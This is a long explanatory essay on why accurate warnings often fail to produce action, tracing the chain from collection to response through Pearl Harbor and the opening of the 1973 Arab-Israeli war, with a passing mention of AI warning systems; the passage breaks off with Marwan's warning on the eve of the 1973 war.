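# Why accurate warnings fail to produce action: intelligence studies from Pearl Harbor to 9/11, and AI warning systems

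## What a warning is and where it can fail

A warning is a message, to someone who can act on it, that a danger is developing. In several of the best-studied surprise attacks, evidence of the danger reached the victim in time, but the victim was still unprepared. Investigators later found reports that had pointed towards Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel in October 1973, and al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts examined Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts and found that the victims repeatedly missed chances to react to unmistakable warnings.

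The warning-response gap is scholars' term for the failure to act in time on a broadly correct warning. Most of what they know about it comes from studying military surprise. People designing warning systems for AI face the same gap, since they too must decide who will act when a danger sign appears.

### From evidence to action

Six steps separate the first trace of an attack from a working defence: collection, interpretation, communication, belief, decision and response. An invented example shows how each can fail. A country holds a small offshore island that a neighbour also claims, and the neighbour intends to land troops there on the last night of September. The country has one patrol aircraft, a few analysts, a defence minister and a battalion in barracks on the mainland.

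Collection fails if, for example, an air force grounds its reconnaissance aircraft to save fuel and nobody photographs the landing craft gathering in a neighbour's harbour. Outsiders tend to suspect this failure first and ask for more collection. Cynthia Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), drew on thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense to argue that faulty analysis has caused more failures than inadequate collection. She added that gaps in collection often result from a mistaken assessment. For example, an air force may not send aircraft if it doesn't expect a landing.

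Even if the aircraft flies and photographs the landing craft, the analyst may remember that the neighbour holds an exercise every September and file the photographs under "exercise". People fit new evidence to what they already think, and an attacker can exploit this habit by announcing an exercise. The analyst also has much else to read. According to Grabo, reports in a crisis arrive faster than anyone can check them, and several that seem to confirm one another may all come from a single source.

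Suppose instead that the analyst reads the photographs correctly and writes on page nine of the weekly summary that a landing "is possible", meaning about one chance in three. The minister reads it this time, but takes "possible" to mean "hardly likely". Grabo reports that such words convey quite different odds even to people who have long discussed the same evidence together. Some services tried assigning numbers to the words, such as 60 to 90% for "probable", but many analysts resisted the precision.

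A clearer message may still be disbelieved. The analysts warned of a landing in April and again in June, and none came. Each warning was a false alarm, meaning that the predicted event did not follow. The term covers both warnings that were wrong and warnings that were right but prompted a response that deterred the attacker. The minister cannot easily tell which kind he received, and after enough false alarms he stops believing the warnings, which is known as warning fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. Grabo gives an example from the first months of the Second World War, when Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, so informants' warnings were right when they gave them. By the time the attack came on 10 May 1940, the French and the Dutch had heard so many warnings that they failed to alert their forces.

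A minister who believes the warning still has to decide whether to act. If reinforcing the island costs 10 million and would reliably prevent a loss of 200 million, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a landing is above 10/200, or 5%. That figure is the response threshold, the probability of harm above which acting costs less than waiting. In general it is C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents. A minister who waits until a landing looks more likely than not has set his threshold ten times too high. Grabo makes the same point about Pearl Harbor: had anyone judged in early December 1941 that the chance of an attack there was even 10%, commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet. But the formula leaves out the risk, which she also stresses, that a visible mobilisation can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian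 of Pearl Harbor, held that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision". SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) pairs this line with a remark by the economist Thomas Schelling that people hold back from acting until they feel certain the moment has come, and by then they have usually missed it.

The minister could still lose the island after giving the order. The army waits for the navy to offer ships, the navy waits for a written request, and the battalion is still on the quay on the last night of September. The operation lacks a case owner, a person or office responsible for following a warning until somebody acts on it or dismisses it.

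If each of the six steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would work a little over half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). In practice the steps are not independent, since one fixed belief can lead to grounded aircraft, a mistaken analyst and a reassured minister. Intelligence services also usually issue a series of warnings rather than just one, as Grabo points out, so if one fails, a later one may still succeed.

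### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that a kind of attack is likely, without details of its time, place or method. An example is "The neighbour wants the island and is buying landing craft." Tactical warning is notice specific enough about time, place or method to guide a particular defensive step, such as "The landing craft are loading tonight."

This distinction by content follows Jack Davis (2003), who wrote about warning for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center. Grabo distinguishes the two by time. For her, warning is tactical when the attacking forces are already moving or beyond recall, and strategic whenever it comes early enough for countermeasures. An agent's report that arrives six weeks before a landing and names the date and the beach is therefore tactical for Davis but strategic for Grabo. Johnathan Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph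 for the US National Intelligence University, found so many contradictory usages among scholars and practitioners that he recommends phasing out both terms.

Distinguishing strategic from tactical warning by content separates two things a recipient can do, which are to prepare for attacks in general and to act against a specific one. Davis compares the government to a householder who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still fit good locks and an alarm. Strategic warning justifies this kind of preparation, including building the means to get tactical warning later. Davis accepts that no intelligence service will ever detect every plot, and cites scholars who argue that a prepared government with no specific warning limits the damage better than a warned government that has prepared nothing. The difficulty is that the government must pay for these preparations without knowing whether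 an attack will ever come.

### Whose failure?

An intelligence failure is a failure to collect, interpret or pass on evidence of a danger. A policy failure occurs when people with the authority to act receive a warning and don't act on it. By these definitions, the grounded aircraft, the misread photographs and the buried paragraph count as intelligence failures, and the minister's delay counts as a policy failure.

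Belief, the middle step in the chain, is difficult to assign to one side. A minister who disregards a clear warning has failed to act on it, but persuading him can also be seen as part of the analysts' job. Grabo took this view, arguing that a warning that does not convince the decision-maker is useless, however correct. The introduction to *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972) describes a meeting at which someone recalled that analysts using her method had forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. A newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, "because no one believed you". Grabo found this funny, but also a fair description of the problem.

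Looking back at 2001, Davis concluded that analysts had given strategic warning and that policy officials had received and believed it, yet the government took no commensurate protective measures. Whether that counts as a failure of strategic warning depends, in his phrase, on "where one places the goal posts". The argument persists partly because the answer affects how money and blame are assigned. Davis's remedy deliberately blurs the line between warning and response. He wanted the officials responsible for defensive measures to take part in warning analysis from the choice of topics onward, so that they would treat its conclusions as their own. Nikki Ikani, in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to judging warnings as simply successes or failures, and grades their outcomes along a spectrum instead.

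Sorting failures into the two kinds is still useful for finding the step at which a warning failed, as long as one does not expect a single cause. If a minister did not believe a warning, for example, buying more satellites does not address that failure.

### Indications and warning

Intelligence services developed a method for the first half of the chain, called indications and warning, which grew out of the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948. In a story that Grabo repeats without vouching for it, President Truman asked who was keeping track of all the indications of Soviet plans. By early 1949 at least two small American groups were doing so. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the government turned this informal work into a weekly meeting of several agencies, soon called the Watch Committee, which lasted until 1975. Thomas Patton explained in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*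 that the work needed its own people because neither daily reporting of events nor longer-range estimates had served the purpose adequately.

The analysts begin by listing what an adversary would do before attacking. Each entry is an indicator, an event that would suggest a danger is developing. *A Study in Indications Methodology*, by Diane Ramsey and Mark Boerner, describes the list used at the National Indications Center, the Watch Committee's permanent staff. It held 123 indicators of war with the Soviet bloc: 28 on intercontinental strike forces, 62 on other military activity and 33 on civilian life. They included moving long-range bombers to forward bases, cancelling soldiers' leave, building shelters and calling scientists home from abroad.

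Collectors then look for these events. An observed instance of an indicator is called an indication. For example, a Soviet bomber's flight over the American aircraft carrier *Constellation* was an indication under the heading of active reconnaissance. *Watchman for All Seasons*, a declassified CIA article, describes the analyst's daily work as matching incoming scraps against the list and going back to small items from long before. Analysts also have to reach a judgement at fixed intervals. The Watch Committee reported one every week, whether or not anything had happened, and it could be positive, negative or qualified. Grabo regarded the long run of negative reports as a kind of insurance because it showed that someone had looked.

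Ramsey and Boerner ran an early experiment on how much a single indication should count. They asked five people experienced in warning to rate 28 of the indicators against seven hypotheses, including surprise attack, limited war and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Ratings ran from −2 (strong evidence against the hypothesis) to +2 (strong evidence for it). The five agreed closely on many indicators and hardly at all on others, and some of the disagreement disappeared once they had defined the hypotheses more exactly. Ramsey and Boerner then averaged the ratings for eight indicators. The averages for limited war and guerrilla war were similar, while surprise attack had a distinct pattern. A sudden softening of Soviet propaganda in a crisis helped to distinguish the general-war hypotheses from the limited ones, since an attacker might want to lull the victim. However, the ratings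 were expert opinion and were not based on a count of what had preceded real attacks.

Grabo recommends Bayes' theorem as a discipline for such judgements. To apply it, analysts divide the probability of seeing an indication if an attack is coming by the probability of seeing it if none is. Multiplying the odds of an attack by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the island's neighbour would cancel its soldiers' leave before 90% of landings, but also does so in 30% of ordinary Septembers. The ratio is 3. If the analysts had put the chance of a landing at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, the odds become 3 to 49 and the chance just under 6%, which is still small but above the minister's 5% threshold.

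The method's early record is weaker than the story about the unbelieved analysts suggests. According to Grabo, by the spring of 1950 both of the American groups were gravely concerned that the Communist bloc was preparing aggression "in one or more areas". This was a strategic warning that did not mention Korea. The groups' reports had a small circulation and probably never reached policy-makers, so the warning failed in communication, before anyone in authority could disbelieve it. A good list of indicators could not have fixed that. With a list, analysts know what to look for and must reach a judgement, but the minister still does not know what to do with a 6% chance, and the army still does not know who is to find the ships.

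### The warning-response problem

The failure of accurate warnings to produce action is called the warning-response problem, a name that comes from diplomacy. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Alexander George and Jane Holl (1997) examined efforts to head off violent conflict. They dealt with crises that were just beginning or slow to develop, in which the attacker's speed and secrecy matter less than in a surprise attack. Many builders of early warning systems assumed that more accurate forecasts would bring quicker action. The forecasts improved, but the builders still complained that decision-makers made little use of them. Christoph Meyer, Florian Otto and colleagues (2010), in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem*, treated the problem as one of persuasion. More recently, Céline Monnier,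 Will Benett and colleagues, in *Warning Without Response*, blamed ambiguous mandates, institutions that work in isolation and the lack of clear triggers for response. They also noted that in some places the gap is merely logistical, because nobody there has the means to respond quickly.

Intelligence scholars had studied this problem for decades before it had this name. *The study of surprise attacks* recounts how the repeated inability of nations to respond to warnings prompted intensive research after the Second World War, much of it on Pearl Harbor and Korea. Most of those studies explained one attack by its own circumstances, and few attempted a general theory. Practitioners still encounter the problem and give it new names. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* uses "Warning Paradox" to describe the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when American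 agencies publicly forecast the attack but the policy response fell short of what the forecast warranted.

Three explanations have been the most influential. Wohlstetter argued that before Pearl Harbor, the signals (evidence of the coming attack) were hard to pick out from too much noise (irrelevant, conflicting or misleading evidence). Betts mainly blames the disbelief of political leaders. He has also argued that some failure is inevitable, a view that Grabo thought few working analysts would share. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the 2001 attacks, pointed to divided responsibility, with agencies holding leads that no one managed as a single case.

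These explanations locate the failure at different steps, so we can use the cases to distinguish between them. If noise was the cause, capable people who had the evidence should have been unable to tell which parts mattered. If disbelief was the cause, leaders must have received a clear warning and rejected it. If divided responsibility was the cause, some officials should have believed the warning but each assumed that the next step was someone else's job.

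## Pearl Harbor, 1941: signals and noise

On Sunday 7 December 1941 the United States and Japan were at peace, and Japanese envoys were still negotiating in Washington. At 7:55 that morning, more than 300 aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the Hawaiian island of Oahu and the American Pacific Fleet at its base there, Pearl Harbor. In less than two hours they caused 3,435 casualties and sank or badly damaged eight battleships. The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), a congressional inquiry, then tried to establish how the attack could have surprised a government that was reading Japan's secret telegrams.

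### What Washington could read

In September 1940 American Army codebreakers broke PURPLE, their name for the cipher machine that Japan's embassies used for their most secret telegrams. Intelligence from this and other diplomatic codes had the cover name MAGIC. The codebreaking historian David Kahn describes its gaps in *Why Weren't We Warned?* (HistoryNet, 1991). PURPLE telegrams usually took hours to solve. Telegrams to consulates, including the one in Honolulu, went in other codes. In one important family of these, the codebreakers failed to solve 10 to 15% of the daily keys or messages, and the rest took a week on average to reach a reader. The main naval code, JN-25, was much harder, and in December 1941 they understood only 10 to 15% of each message. Washington therefore learned Japan's negotiating instructions almost as soon as Japan's ambassadors did, but knew very little about the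 orders going to Japan's fleet.

Few people saw MAGIC. The codebreakers translated 50 to 75 messages a day, and intelligence officers carried the most important ones in locked briefcases to the president, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, the heads of the two services and a few of their staff, then took them back and burned them. This protected the secret, since Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned they were broken. But it also kept the material from people who needed it. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), the Central Intelligence Group's digest of the committee's findings, gives several examples. The FBI, whose job was to catch spies, never learned that Tokyo had sent its embassy in Washington an outline of the secrets it wanted. The general in charge of the Army's intelligence branch had no access to MAGIC, although one of his subordinates delivered it to others.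 Nobody kept a record of who had seen which message.

The two commanders in Hawaii were not on the MAGIC distribution list either. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army forces assigned to defend it. The Navy sent Kimmel occasional paraphrases. The Army sent Short none of the material, because it distrusted the security of its own codes and because its head of intelligence thought the Navy was passing the material on. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, and Admiral Turner, his head of war plans, both believed that Kimmel was receiving MAGIC, and neither checked in more than six months.

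In late September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into areas and report which warships lay in each, including any tied up side by side at the same wharf. Washington had a translation by 9 October, according to *Pearl Harbor: Why, How, Fleet Salvage and Final Appraisal*, but Kimmel never saw the message, which later became famous. The request now looks like a grid for bombers, but according to Kahn, officials at the time took it as a sign of how thorough Japanese spies were, or as a way to shorten telegrams. Tokyo was also asking about ships in the Philippines, at the Panama Canal and in three ports on the American west coast. Between 1 August and 6 December, 59 intercepts of this kind concerned the Philippines and only 20 Hawaii.

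The committee agreed that nobody could have deduced a bombing plan from the grid message, but it thought Washington should have noticed the special interest in the fleet's base and told Kimmel. It is doubtful that the grid mattered to the attack at all. When Americans questioned Japanese officers after the war about the information the attacking force had used, the officers did not mention the consulate's reports on berths.

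### The warning of 27 November

By late November the Secretary of State had told Stark that negotiations with Japan were over for all practical purposes, and Japanese ships were moving south along the coast of Indochina. On 27 November Stark sent Kimmel a telegram that began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning". In it he forecast an aggressive Japanese move within days, probably a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (the neck of land between Thailand and Malaya) or Borneo. He also ordered Kimmel to carry out "an appropriate defensive deployment".

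*The War Warning of November 27th*, from the Hewitt Inquiry, a later naval investigation, records testimony that shows how differently people understood the phrase "war warning". Turner had expected Kimmel to send his carriers to sea and his submarines out on guard, and to bring ships and shore defences to high readiness. He did not spell this out because the Navy Department gave its commanders broad discretion. Admiral Bloch, who was at Pearl Harbor, could not recall coming across the term before. Kimmel never asked what it meant, and Stark did not require him to report what he had done.

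*Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995), a Pentagon review of how the Navy and Army had treated the two men, found that Kimmel took the order as an instruction to continue what he was already doing. For several weeks he had been sending submarines and aircraft to patrol around Wake and Midway, and hunting for submarines outside Pearl Harbor. He kept his ships in port with their bows towards the entrance so that they could leave quickly.

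The Army sent Short a telegram the same day. *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University, includes its text, which described "hostile action possible at any moment" and added that the United States wanted Japan to commit the first overt act. The telegram ordered Short to undertake reconnaissance and any other measures he thought necessary, but without alarming civilians or revealing American intentions. Short knew the Navy had taken over long-range reconnaissance, so he decided the order was badly worded and assumed the Navy was flying the patrols. His reply described precautions against sabotage but did not mention reconnaissance, and apparently nobody in the War Department noticed the omission.

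Short kept his fighters on four hours' notice and stored his anti-aircraft ammunition some distance from the guns. Kimmel assumed that the Army had put its radar, guns and fighters on alert. Dorn observed that the two men were on cordial terms but that each felt it improper to ask about the other's professional business.

Both services had considered the danger of an air raid on Pearl Harbor earlier in 1941. In a January letter, the Secretary of the Navy ranked bombing from the air first among the dangers to the base. The letter appears in *Critical Period*, a chapter from one of the official inquiries. Kimmel wrote in February that a surprise attack was possible, and in March the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii produced a joint estimate that included a surprise attack from the air.

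By November attention had moved elsewhere. A telegram of 24 November warned of a "surprise aggressive movement", which covered a raid as well as a landing. The telegram of 27 November was more urgent and more specific, but the places it named drew attention away from Hawaii. Stark testified that he had named the places where his best intelligence suggested the attack would come. Turner expected some kind of attack on Hawaii, but left it out because he did not expect a landing there.

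For Hawaii, this was only strategic warning. Dorn concluded that Kimmel and Short expected Washington to give them tactical warning if Hawaii became a target, while military leaders in Washington thought they had already put Hawaii on guard.

More evidence arrived over the next ten days. Between 3 and 6 December, Kimmel heard four times that Japanese diplomatic posts were destroying their codes. Nearly all the Army and Navy experts who testified later said that this meant war. Kimmel did not think the news vitally important and did not tell Short, who said afterwards that no other information would have affected him more. Short's claim is hard to assess, because there is some evidence that his own staff had heard the news and told him. Kimmel also knew that naval intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, but did not tell Short.

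### The last day

On the evening of 6 December the codebreakers had the first 13 parts of a 14-part Japanese reply to the latest American note. President Roosevelt read them at 9:30 and said they meant war, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence This Week in History 6 December 1941*. That night, the officers handling the message did not get it to Stark or General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff.

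The last part arrived in the morning with an instruction to deliver the whole reply at 1 p.m. Washington time, 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. As soon as Marshall saw this, he tried to warn the Pacific commanders. Stark had hesitated because he thought the outposts were already alert and did not want to confuse them. The Army's radio could not reach Hawaii, but the officer responsible did not tell Marshall, and the warning went by commercial telegraph. According to the radio-history site OTRCAT, it reached the telegraph company's Honolulu office at 7:33 a.m., 22 minutes before the attack.

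By then the defenders had already sunk a small submarine, according to the official timings reproduced in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. It was first sighted as a suspicious object at 6:30 in the prohibited area off the harbour, and by 6:45 a patrol plane and the destroyer *Ward* had sunk it. The ship's report reached the watch officer at the naval base at 7:12, and he told his chief of staff.

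At 7:02 two Army privates practising on the radar at Opana had picked up aircraft more than 130 miles away. They telephoned the information centre, but most of the staff there had left for breakfast. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who was on his second day of training for the job according to the National Park Service, took the report. He knew that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due that morning, so he told the privates not to worry, as the Service's *Opana Radar Site* recounts.

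Tyler's reasoning was sound given what he knew. Bombers were due, so a flight of aircraft was likely to appear on the radar whether or not an attack was coming. Knowing about the submarine or the missing carriers would have made the innocent explanation less convincing, but the Navy held that information, and Short had told too few of his own officers about the war warning.

The radar gave 53 minutes' warning, enough time to man guns, but Short's fighters were on four hours' notice and the fleet needed several hours to get out through the narrow channel. Most of the useful preparation had to happen before any tactical warning. Even after the attack, the services failed to combine their information. The radar crew had tracked the Japanese planes flying back to the north, but neither service used the track to search for the carriers, and Kimmel said he did not hear of it for two days.

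### Wohlstetter's explanation

For years after the attack, Americans argued over whether the commanders had been negligent or Roosevelt had let it happen so that he could enter the war. Roberta Wohlstetter of RAND, a research organisation that advised the military, offered an explanation that required neither. She drew largely on the 39 volumes of congressional hearings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. The Pentagon at first classified her study, and for a time she could not read her own research, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019).

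Wohlstetter (1962) argued in *Pearl Harbor* that the government had plenty of signals but could not pick them out from the noise. She did not require a signal to be conclusive, and before the attack almost every signal had another reasonable explanation.

The missing carriers are a good example. On 1 December the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs after one month instead of the usual six. The next day Kimmel's intelligence officer told him there was no reliable information on four carriers. Kahn points out that carriers had also vanished from the radio traffic in February and July 1941. Both times analysts had guessed correctly that they were in home waters. They made the same guess in December, when the carriers were on their way to Hawaii.

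In January, the American ambassador in Tokyo had reported a more direct clue, a story from the Peruvian minister that Japan planned a mass surprise attack on Pearl Harbor if there was trouble with the United States. The story was correct, but it was hearsay. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* explains that the United States had neither the sources in Japan to check it nor an independent agency to compare it with other reports, and it led to no action.

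Wohlstetter also argued that people notice the signals they are listening for. In 1941 American officials were watching for a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia, and they had plenty of evidence that they could fit to one or the other. *Pearl Harbor Estimating*, a CIA retrospective for intelligence officers, similarly blames a faulty stereotype of an enemy nation. The stereotype affected judgements of Japan's skill as well as its intentions. American naval exercises in the 1930s and a British raid on the Italian fleet at Taranto in 1940 had shown that carriers could attack a harbour, but American experts underestimated Japan's ability to do it on this scale.

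Thomas Schelling developed this point in his foreword to the book, which SKMurphy quotes. He thought the government was about as expectant as a government can be: "We just expected wrong." He argued that planners had confused the unfamiliar with the improbable. A possibility that nobody has studied looks strange, so people judge it unlikely and see no need to study it. He called the result a "poverty of expectations", meaning a routine preoccupation with a few familiar dangers. He also thought American planners had forgotten that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target". The United States wanted the fleet to deter Japan, but once Japan had decided on war, the fleet was the obvious thing to destroy.

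Secrecy and rivalry made matters worse by keeping the evidence apart. Schelling compared some intelligence to a string of pearls too precious to wear. Wohlstetter argued that the evidence was scattered among several agencies and that nobody at the centre had put it together.

Her last point is that in hindsight, people remember the clues that pointed to an attack and forget the rest. She compared them to readers of a detective story who find the clues easy to spot because they turned to the last page first. The 9/11 Commission later quoted her on this. Hindsight also distorts the evidence historians inherit, because investigators who know where the bombs fell look for messages about that place. The 20 intercepts about ships in Hawaii are much more striking to someone who has not seen the 59 about the Philippines.

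### Planning without certainty

Wohlstetter ends her book by asking governments to accept uncertainty and learn to live with it, rather than concluding that better intelligence would solve the problem. No source would give them certainty, she wrote, and their plans "must work without it."

*Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) takes this further by comparing 1941 with the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Wohlstetter argued that in both cases Americans underestimated the risks their opponent would take, and the opponent underestimated America's willingness to respond. The outcomes differed greatly. In 1962 reconnaissance aircraft photographed the missile sites while they were still being built, and President Kennedy had several days to choose a naval blockade over an air strike.

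She drew two recommendations from the comparison, neither of which requires foresight. Analysts should state the assumptions they use to interpret new observations, so that they can revise those assumptions. Governments should prepare a finer range of responses, so that an official with ambiguous evidence has options between doing nothing and full mobilisation.

Smaller responses can be justified on weaker evidence. In the island example, reinforcement was worth doing above a probability of 5%. Suppose the minister could also post lookouts for 1 million and thereby prevent half of the 200 million loss. The response threshold for lookouts is 1 million divided by 100 million, or 1%. If reinforcement were his only option, he would have to wait for stronger evidence, which might not arrive in time.

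A modern reanalysis supports her emphasis on acting under uncertainty, but is more critical of how analysts interpreted the missing carriers. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) applied a Bayesian model to the months before Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that carriers on their way to attack Pearl Harbor always keep silent, and that other carriers are silent a fifth of the time. Silence is then five times as likely if an attack is coming. An officer who had put the chance of an attack at 2% should raise it to about 9%, close to the 10% at which Grabo thought commanders would have dispersed the fleet. The carriers would still most likely be somewhere else. The paper likewise found the probabilities of particular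 attacks fairly low, but the consequences so large that the calculation could have been valuable to decision-makers.

### Was the evidence there at all?

Wohlstetter wrote that the failure came "not for want of the relevant materials" but from a surplus of irrelevant ones. Kahn rejected this theory and replied that there were no true signals. Japan never sent a message saying that it would attack Pearl Harbor. It never mentioned the target in a radio message to the ships of the strike force, and it did not tell its ambassadors or consuls of the plan, so the codebreakers could not discover it from diplomatic traffic.

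American stations picked up some relevant messages before the attack, but these were in the Japanese naval code, and codebreakers did not solve them until afterwards. Intercepts in an appendix from the Naval History and Heritage Command show that Japan's carrier force practised refuelling at sea almost every day between 4 October and 15 November, and drilled in attacking ships with aerial torpedoes. Kahn thinks that anyone who sees a sign of Pearl Harbor in these messages is again reading with hindsight. If they had been solved in time, Kimmel would at least have learned that the carriers were preparing for a long voyage. Washington had too few codebreakers and linguists for all the Japanese traffic, and it had put diplomatic messages first.

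After the attack, codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort worked day and night on JN-25, the Japanese naval code, until they could read parts of it. They concluded that Japan's next major target was the American base at Midway. When the Japanese arrived in June 1942, six months after Pearl Harbor, American aircraft were ready and sank four of their carriers.

Ariel Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* (1987) compared Pearl Harbor with Midway and attributed the surprise of 1941 to missing evidence rather than noise. In Levite's account, the Americans had poor information before Pearl Harbor, but they used good information well when they had it before Midway. If Levite is right, the remedy is better intelligence collection, which most scholars of surprise had come to regard as the less important part of the problem.

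Betts was one of those scholars, and he defended the prevailing view against Levite in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989). Levite answered in the same issue of the journal. The wider record gives Betts good grounds, since his own earlier study had found several victims who failed to react to unmistakable warnings, and better evidence does not help a government that will not act on it. The comparison with Midway is also flawed because the two countries were already at war in June 1942, and nobody needed to persuade American commanders that Japan might attack an American base. They had better evidence than Kimmel and were also much readier to believe it, so comparing the two cases cannot show which difference mattered more.

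Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, later compared a larger set of failures and successes and concluded that prevention requires both precise tactical intelligence and decision-makers willing to listen. According to a review from Air University Press, he found both lacking at Pearl Harbor.

### What survives of the theory

Kahn and Levite most weaken Wohlstetter's claim that the relevant materials were available. The best material for predicting the target was in naval messages that nobody could read. But Kahn goes too far when he says there were no true signals, because he counts as a signal only something close to a statement of the plan. The grid message and the missing carriers were weak signals, and the radar sighting was a strong one.

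Much of the noise was also accurate. Japan attacked the Philippines on the same day as Hawaii, so the intercepts about ships there, which drew attention away from Pearl Harbor, were also signals of a real attack. Officials who expected war in Southeast Asia had read most of their evidence correctly, but they treated that well-supported expectation as if it ruled out an attack on Hawaii.

American forces in the Philippines had their own PURPLE machine, as Kahn notes, and Japan surprised them too, which weakens the argument about secrecy. The committee thought Washington should have sent Kimmel and Short more of its intelligence. But it was unsure what they would have done with it, given how they had handled the intelligence they did receive.

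Wohlstetter's point about expectations holds up best, and the strongest evidence for it comes from the last ninety minutes before the attack. The reports of a submarine in the prohibited area and a large flight of aircraft on the radar were conspicuous, and a shortage of codebreakers cannot explain the response to them. The people who received these reports had little reason to think that Hawaii was in danger, and they treated them as matters to check or explain.

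Hawaii was still at a low level of alert ten days after a war warning, and noise cannot explain why. Officials in Washington and Hawaii believed war was close, but each assumed somebody else had taken the next step. Washington assumed Kimmel and Short had gone on alert. Short assumed the Navy was flying patrols, and Kimmel assumed the Army was ready to meet an air attack. Divided responsibility explains these assumptions better than noise or disbelief does. Wohlstetter described the rivalry between the services, and Schelling's foreword mentions dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of", but the phrase "signals and noise" tends to obscure this part of their account. The committee treated divided responsibility as central and recommended merging Army and Navy intelligence. But it did not blame the system alone, because it thought no amount of coordination could make up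 for a lack of alertness and imagination.

Wohlstetter's advice to plan without certainty does not depend on who is right about the evidence. Kimmel believed that proper air reconnaissance had to cover the full circle around Hawaii for a sustained period, and he lacked the aircraft for it. Dorn replied that Kimmel could have flown partial patrols and posted cruisers and destroyers as lookouts. Dorn judged that these steps might not have found the Japanese carriers or prevented the attack, but that using the forces already in Hawaii differently could have reduced the losses.

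## The October 1973 war: false alarms and a fixed belief

On the afternoon of 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai and Syrian troops advanced on the Golan Heights, territories that Israel had captured in 1967. It was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel won the war in under three weeks, but about 2,656 of its soldiers died and more than 7,200 soldiers and civilians were injured, according to the Israel State Archives.

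Reservists made up most of Israel's army, and they needed about 48 hours to mobilise and reach the front. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) explains that Israel assumed it would see Egypt preparing at least that long before an attack. Israel had better grounds for confidence than the United States had in 1941, because its analysts could count the tanks across the canal, while American analysts had lost track of Japan's carriers.

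### What Israel saw

Shlaim (1976) argues in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* that Israeli intelligence had ample and accurate information about the enemy's movements but misjudged their purpose. On the eve of the war, analysts counted 1,350 Egyptian tanks and 2,000 artillery pieces, and estimated 100,000 troops. Israel had 450 soldiers in its forts along the canal, with 44 guns and 90 tanks nearby and another 200 tanks a few hours away. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, said the numbers alone could give you a stroke, according to The Forward's *In the Trenches, Panic and Disillusionment*.

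Egypt had prepared an innocent explanation for massing troops near the canal. Since the late 1960s it had held a yearly exercise there, so that Israelis would get used to seeing troops gather and leave. About a week before the war it announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October it announced that it was releasing 20,000 of them. Copple points out that Egypt could succeed without complete secrecy, as long as it created enough doubt to stop Israel from calling up its reserves two days early.

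Other evidence was harder to explain as an exercise. King Hussein of Jordan, whose country was officially at war with Israel, secretly flew in on 25 September to see Prime Minister Golda Meir. He had also come in May and August, when he said the situation could not last, according to Brookings' *Enigma*. Historians still disagree about how explicit his September warning was. Then the Soviet Union, which armed both Egypt and Syria, flew its advisers' families out, according to Israel State Archives' *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014). In minutes reported by Israel National News, Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told the General Staff that he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in the two countries.

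On Friday 5 October the army went on its highest alert but did not call up the reserves. Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, sees this as deliberate risk management by the chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, who also reinforced the front line that day. These measures resemble the graded response Wohlstetter recommended.

The clearest warning came that night from Ashraf Marwan, whom The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* describes as a confidant of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. Zvi Zamir, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, had gone to London to meet him. Meir's military secretary woke her with the news at 3:50 on Saturday morning, according to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* (2023). The full report followed by telegram, which the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* gives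 in translation. Marwan said that Sadat had chosen the date on 25 September and that the Egyptians would build five or six bridges across the canal. He also reported that Egypt had already sent warships to Libya, and that airliners due to fly from London and Munich to Cairo had gone to Benghazi without their passengers. He put the chance of an attack that day at 99%, leaving 1% for the possibility that Sadat would change his mind.

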